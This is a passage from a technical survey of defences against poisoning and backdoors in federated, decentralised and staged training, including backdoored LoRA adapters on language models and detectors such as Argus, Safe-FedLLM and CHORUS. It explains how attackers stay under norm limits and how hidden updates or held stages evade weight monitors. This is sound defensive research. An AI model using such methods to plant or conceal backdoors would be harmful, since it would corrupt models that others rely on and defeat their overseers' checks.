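The server gets the right total, but C's message is the smallest of the three. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and let the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked number gives no information about the true one.

This prevents any monitor that examines clients one at a time from working. The server can't compute the norm of C's update, compare its direction with A's or check it against C's earlier updates. Three honest clients with a change of 15 each would have produced the same total. The server can still clip the total, add noise to it or compare it with earlier totals, but it can't tell from an unusual total whose update to leave out. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation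 for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a client from submitting a harmful update.

### Proving that an update is short enough

*ByzSFL* (2025) points out that even a limit on the norm is hard to enforce when updates are encrypted. One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client prove a statement about its update without revealing anything else about it. The client could prove that the norm is below a limit, or that it carried out a training step correctly. A proof of correct training doesn't rule out poisoning, because a client that trains correctly on poisoned data could also provide one.

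Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, combine norm proofs with secure aggregation:

1. Each client encrypts its update with its own key. It sends the result to the server with proofs that the update's norm and largest entry are within set limits.
2. The client splits its key into shares and sends them, encrypted, to a committee of other clients.
3. The server drops clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining encrypted updates.
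4. Each committee member adds up the shares it holds from those clients. From these sums the server recovers the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates.

The proofs take most of the clients' computing time. On one core of an Apple M4 chip, a client needed about 1.1 seconds for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of 16,000. The time grows almost in proportion to the update's length, so the 270,000-weight classifier in FedMAST's tests would take about four minutes per round, and ResNet-18 nearly three hours. FedMAST, which works only when the updates are visible, added only about 2.7 seconds per round in Subramanian and colleagues' tests.

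Armadillo's main improvement is that it reduces waiting time. The server has to wait for slow devices in every round of messages. Armadillo needs three rounds for each sum, whereas ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same guarantee, needs nine to 13. With 1,000 simulated clients, one sum took 37–55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203–341 seconds with ACORN-robust.

Norm proofs guarantee that malicious clients can influence the sum only through updates within the limits. As in the earlier two-weight example, an attacker can stay within them by sending a shorter update in the same direction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks evade norm limits, and describe the limits as a first line of defence. They cite an analysis in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest norms stopped nearly all backdoors that relied on scaled-up updates. An honest client above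 the limit could shrink its update before proving its norm, so the server wouldn't have to reject it. Norm proofs in effect allow clipping when updates are hidden, but they don't replace a detector.

### Running the detector out of sight

A detector can also work on updates that nobody sees in full. With secret sharing, C could split its 40 into random pieces such as 12, 53 and −25 and give each to a different party. No party learns the 40, but together they can compute with it. Ma and colleagues describe Eiffel, a system in which every client secret-shares its update with all the others, who can then jointly run any check on it. Each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients.

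Other systems split the updates between two or more servers, which can be faster. The updates stay private only if the servers don't pool their pieces, and Ma and colleagues note that this is hard to ensure if one organisation owns all the servers.

Comparing clients would add a lot of work. FLAME's clustering needs the cosine between every pair of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so a straightforward calculation for ResNet-18 takes about 55 billion multiplications per round. That is easy with ordinary numbers but demanding with secret shares.

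Trusted hardware, which CrowdGuard uses to inspect models, avoids this overhead by decrypting the updates inside a protected area called an enclave. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains how a client can check which program the enclave is running. The enclave produces a report signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses, and the client verifies the report before opening an encrypted channel.

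In principle, any of the federated detectors could run in an enclave and release only the filtered average. The enclave could also store the per-client history that FedMAST's drift score needs. A hundred ResNet-18 updates take about 4.5 gigabytes, which is a lot for some enclaves but not for an ordinary server. Vicente et al. (2025) warn in *Modular Federated Learning* that enclaves restrict what machine learning they can run, and that the components enclaves rely on need auditing. Still, an enclave looks like the most practical way to keep a full detector, provided the clients trust the chip's manufacturer.

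### Training between neighbours

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own model, sends it to a few neighbours, and averages the models it receives with its own. A node with three neighbours has only three other models to compare, and if its own data are unusual, all three may differ noticeably from its model.

Backdoors also spread from node to node. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 nodes, one of them malicious. The attack success rate passed 80% at the attacker's direct neighbours and averaged about 60% over all honest nodes. Rejecting three-quarters of the attacker's updates still left an average success rate of 34%. When the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, the rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds.

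Their defence, Argus, makes use of the fact that all of a sender's neighbours receive the same model. Instead of comparing weights, they compare what they find in the model:

1. For each possible label, a node searches for a small pattern that makes the received model choose that label. It tries the patterns on its own images, at most one per class.
2. If the best pattern works more than half the time, the node flags the model and asks the sender's other neighbours what they found.
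3. It compares the patterns by their spatial structure, using only the strongest 5% of pixels. It rejects the model if enough neighbours (one, by default) found a similar pattern.
4. After two rejections in a row, the node stops using the sender's models. Another rejection within three rounds excludes the sender permanently.

The second opinion is necessary because uneven data cause false alarms. A node with mostly pictures of birds will produce a model that tends to predict "bird", and a neighbour can easily find a pattern that makes it do so. But that pattern depends on the neighbour's own pictures, so another neighbour will find a different one. With a real backdoor, both should find something like the attacker's trigger. On very uneven data, nodes that acted on the first step alone rejected 82% of all models. Cross-checking reduced this to 14%, about the share that was malicious.

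The table gives attack success, then main-task accuracy, when two of the 16 nodes are attackers. TinyImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes. The last row is for nodes that are given the identities of the attackers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, very uneven | CIFAR-10, less uneven | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% / 35.3% | 72.4% / 43.2% | 99.8% / 69.4% | 46.9% / 28.3% |
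| Multi-Krum | 17.8% / 41.5% | 15.1% / 47.4% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
| Argus | 6.9% / 45.6% | 1.7% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 72.8% | 0.0% / 43.3% |
| Attackers known | 0.1% / 48.4% | 0.1% / 54.7% | 0.0% / 73.5% | 0.0% / 48.2% |

Multi-Krum, which compares weights, did surprisingly well with so few models to compare. Biswas and colleagues point out that the attackers ignored their neighbours' models to preserve the backdoor, so the attackers' weights drifted away from everyone else's. A distance test is good at detecting such drift. Multi-Krum also rejected one of three neighbours in every round, whether or not any was malicious, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy.

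Permanent exclusion is safe only if false alarms are rare. On CIFAR-10, Argus rejected about 1.1% of honest models and 80% of malicious ones. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest neighbour is rejected twice in a row and then again within three rounds is $0.011^2 \times (1 - 0.989^3)$, or about four in a million starting from any given round. The same chance for an attacker is 63%. But on FEMNIST, the false positive rate was between 27% and 40%, depending on the trigger. That rate may count models from honest neighbours that a node had already excluded. Accuracy barely fell, but models trained on some writers' handwriting may have reached few other nodes.

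Argus also needs enough honest nodes to confirm that a model is suspicious. On a ring, where each node has two neighbours, Biswas and colleagues placed two attackers side by side. The two honest nodes next to them had no other honest node to confirm what they flagged, and attack success there was 48.5%, compared with an average of 5.7% at the other honest nodes. When four of eight nodes were attackers and all eight were connected to each other, Argus caught only 16% of malicious models and attack success was 26%.

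The method looks for small patches, so it doesn't cover semantic triggers such as the striped wall. It also made a training round take 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST and nine times as long on TinyImageNet, because each node has to search for a pattern for every label. The extra network traffic was negligible. Neighbours have to run each other's models, so the method can't be combined with the usual form of secure aggregation.

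### Small adapters on a large model

A language model with eight billion weights is too large for most clients to train in full or send every round. They usually train a LoRA adapter instead. Each large weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and the client adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but with $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have only 65,536. The clients and server exchange only $A$ and $B$, so the monitor has access to every weight that training changed.

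Monitoring only the adapters takes much less memory than monitoring the whole model. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters with 3.41 million weights each for a model with eight billion. Ten of these adapters take 136 megabytes at four bytes per weight, while ten copies of the whole model would take about 160 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight.

But the same change to the model can come from different adapters. If $B = 2$ and $A = 3$, their product is 6, and it is also 6 if $B = 3$ and $A = 2$. A detector that compares $A$ and $B$ separately would measure a difference between two clients that changed the model identically. Comparing the products avoids this but takes more computation.

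Averaging causes another problem, because if the server averages the two clients' values of $B$ and $A$ separately, it gets 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, not 6. With real matrices, the product of the averages includes one client's $B$ multiplied by the other's $A$, a combination neither client trained. Checking each adapter on its own doesn't cover these combinations.

### Detectors tested on language models

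Tao and colleagues' detector, Safe-FedLLM, is a simple classifier that takes as input the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. Before the real training starts, the developers train the classifier on labelled honest and malicious updates from a simulation. During the real training, the server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

The tests had ten clients, three of which trained on harmful answers. On one combination of datasets, the model gave no recognisably harmful answer to 91% of dangerous requests when all clients were honest. With the three malicious clients, that share fell to 52% under plain averaging. FLAME and FoolsGold barely helped (53% each), and Multi-Krum reached 60%. The three versions of Safe-FedLLM reached 84–92%.

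The harmful behaviour needed no trigger, so these were not backdoor tests. The set-up also put the older methods at a disadvantage. The server sampled only three clients per round, so malicious clients were in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and three updates are too few for clustering to be very informative. Safe-FedLLM had the advantage of labelled examples of the kind of update it would face.

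Its classifier also became less precise as training went on and the updates drifted away from those it was trained on. Two of the three versions therefore stop updating clients' scores after round 20 of 100, so a client that turns malicious later keeps its good score. The third has each client train a second adapter, used only for checking, from a fixed starting point. This worked best, but it relies on the client to use the same data for both adapters, which the server can't verify. Tao and colleagues add that the classifier requires clients to start from the same random seed as its training examples, and may not transfer to another language model.

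The classifier for finished adapters by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also needs labelled examples, and they tested it on smaller models, with two to three billion weights.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a weight monitor against backdoors in language models. Sixteen nodes, each with three neighbours, trained adapters for models of seven and eight billion weights. One node planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a certain word. Without a defence, the attack's success rate at that node's neighbours averaged 48–63% across two models and two datasets.

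They adapted AlignIns, which checks directions and signs, to each node's neighbourhood. It caught 75–97% of the malicious adapters and kept attack success at about 1% or less in three of the four settings. In the fourth, attack success averaged 23%, mainly because of one run. But it also rejected 34–37% of honest adapters. Much of this is because each node in the adapted version rejects one adapter per round, so a node with no malicious neighbour must reject an honest one. Even if every node with a malicious neighbour chose correctly, honest nodes would reject at least 12 (29%) of the 42 honest adapters they receive in a round.

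Their own defence, CHORUS, tests the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Each node prompts the model it receives with an example that contains an odd word and ends in a refusal, then makes a harmless request containing the same word. The word doesn't have to be the attacker's trigger. A backdoored model is more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, and the sender's neighbours vote on the results.

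A second test looks for a refusal that the received model has memorised. The node collects phrases that this model tends to produce and measures how much more likely each becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. Suppose the example raises a phrase's average log-probability per token from −4 to −1 in the node's own model, but only from −0.4 to −0.2 in the received one. The ratio of the gains is 0.2/3, or about 0.07, which suggests that the received model had already memorised the phrase.

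Together, the two tests caught every malicious adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones, while either test alone missed 8–10% of malicious adapters. Attack success fell to 2.2% or less, but training took three to four times as long. CHORUS was built for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that inserts a false fact or a flaw in a program would need different tests. A weight monitor doesn't have to be designed for a particular kind of behaviour, which is a good reason to keep developing one for adapters.

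### A model divided into stages

Several machines can also train a model too large for any one of them, with each machine holding a few consecutive layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a participant holding one middle stage of a one-billion-parameter model could plant a backdoor with little change in validation loss. No other participant holds that stage's weights, so none can compute an update for it or compare it with another copy. The paper leaves defences to future work.

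The nearest existing safeguard is *SENTINEL* (2026), which places trusted verifiers between the stages to check the activations and gradients passed between machines. The verifiers don't check weights. A stage with a well-hidden backdoor may send ordinary activations for ordinary inputs, so it isn't clear that they would notice it. If several machines held copies of the same stage, a trusted party could compare their weight changes as a federated server does, but it would need access to weights that the machines don't normally send.

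### The gap in scale

Modern language models typically have tens to hundreds of billions of weights, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. The tests are much smaller:

| System tested | Largest model or update | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| FedMAST | 270,000 weights | 100 clients, ten per round |
| Armadillo's norm proofs | Update of about 16,000 numbers | 1,000 in the timing simulation |
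| Argus | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | 16 nodes, 32 in some tests |
| Safe-FedLLM | Eight billion weights, 3.41 million trained | Ten clients, three per round |
| CHORUS | Eight billion weights, adapters of about 80 megabytes | 16 nodes |

A model with 100 billion weights is about 12 times as large as the largest in the table and 370,000 times as large as FedMAST's classifier. The size of the frozen model may matter less for adapters, because the monitor reads only the part that clients train. Safe-FedLLM's adapters are smaller than ResNet-18, so FedMAST or FreqFed could process them easily. But we can't tell from results on image classifiers whether the backdoors would stand out.

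The small number of participants in these tests is less of a problem if the participants are organisations. Sixteen hospitals or banks would be a realistic group, but a phone keyboard has millions of users, far more than any of these tests included.

Weight monitoring is especially hard when updates are hidden and the model is a language model. Proving the norm of a 3.41-million-weight adapter would take a client about 52 minutes per round at Armadillo's speed. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models because they consider federated training of such models generally impractical.

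In split learning, a language model that learns to predict the next word uses the client's text, shifted by one position, as its labels. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it essential to keep the labels on the client, which favours the U-shaped arrangement that SafeSplit monitors. But SafeSplit's published tests used image classifiers with at most a few tens of millions of weights. Storing ten versions of the backbone of an eight-billion-weight model would take up to 160 gigabytes, though far less if the server trained only an adapter and stored versions of the adapter instead.
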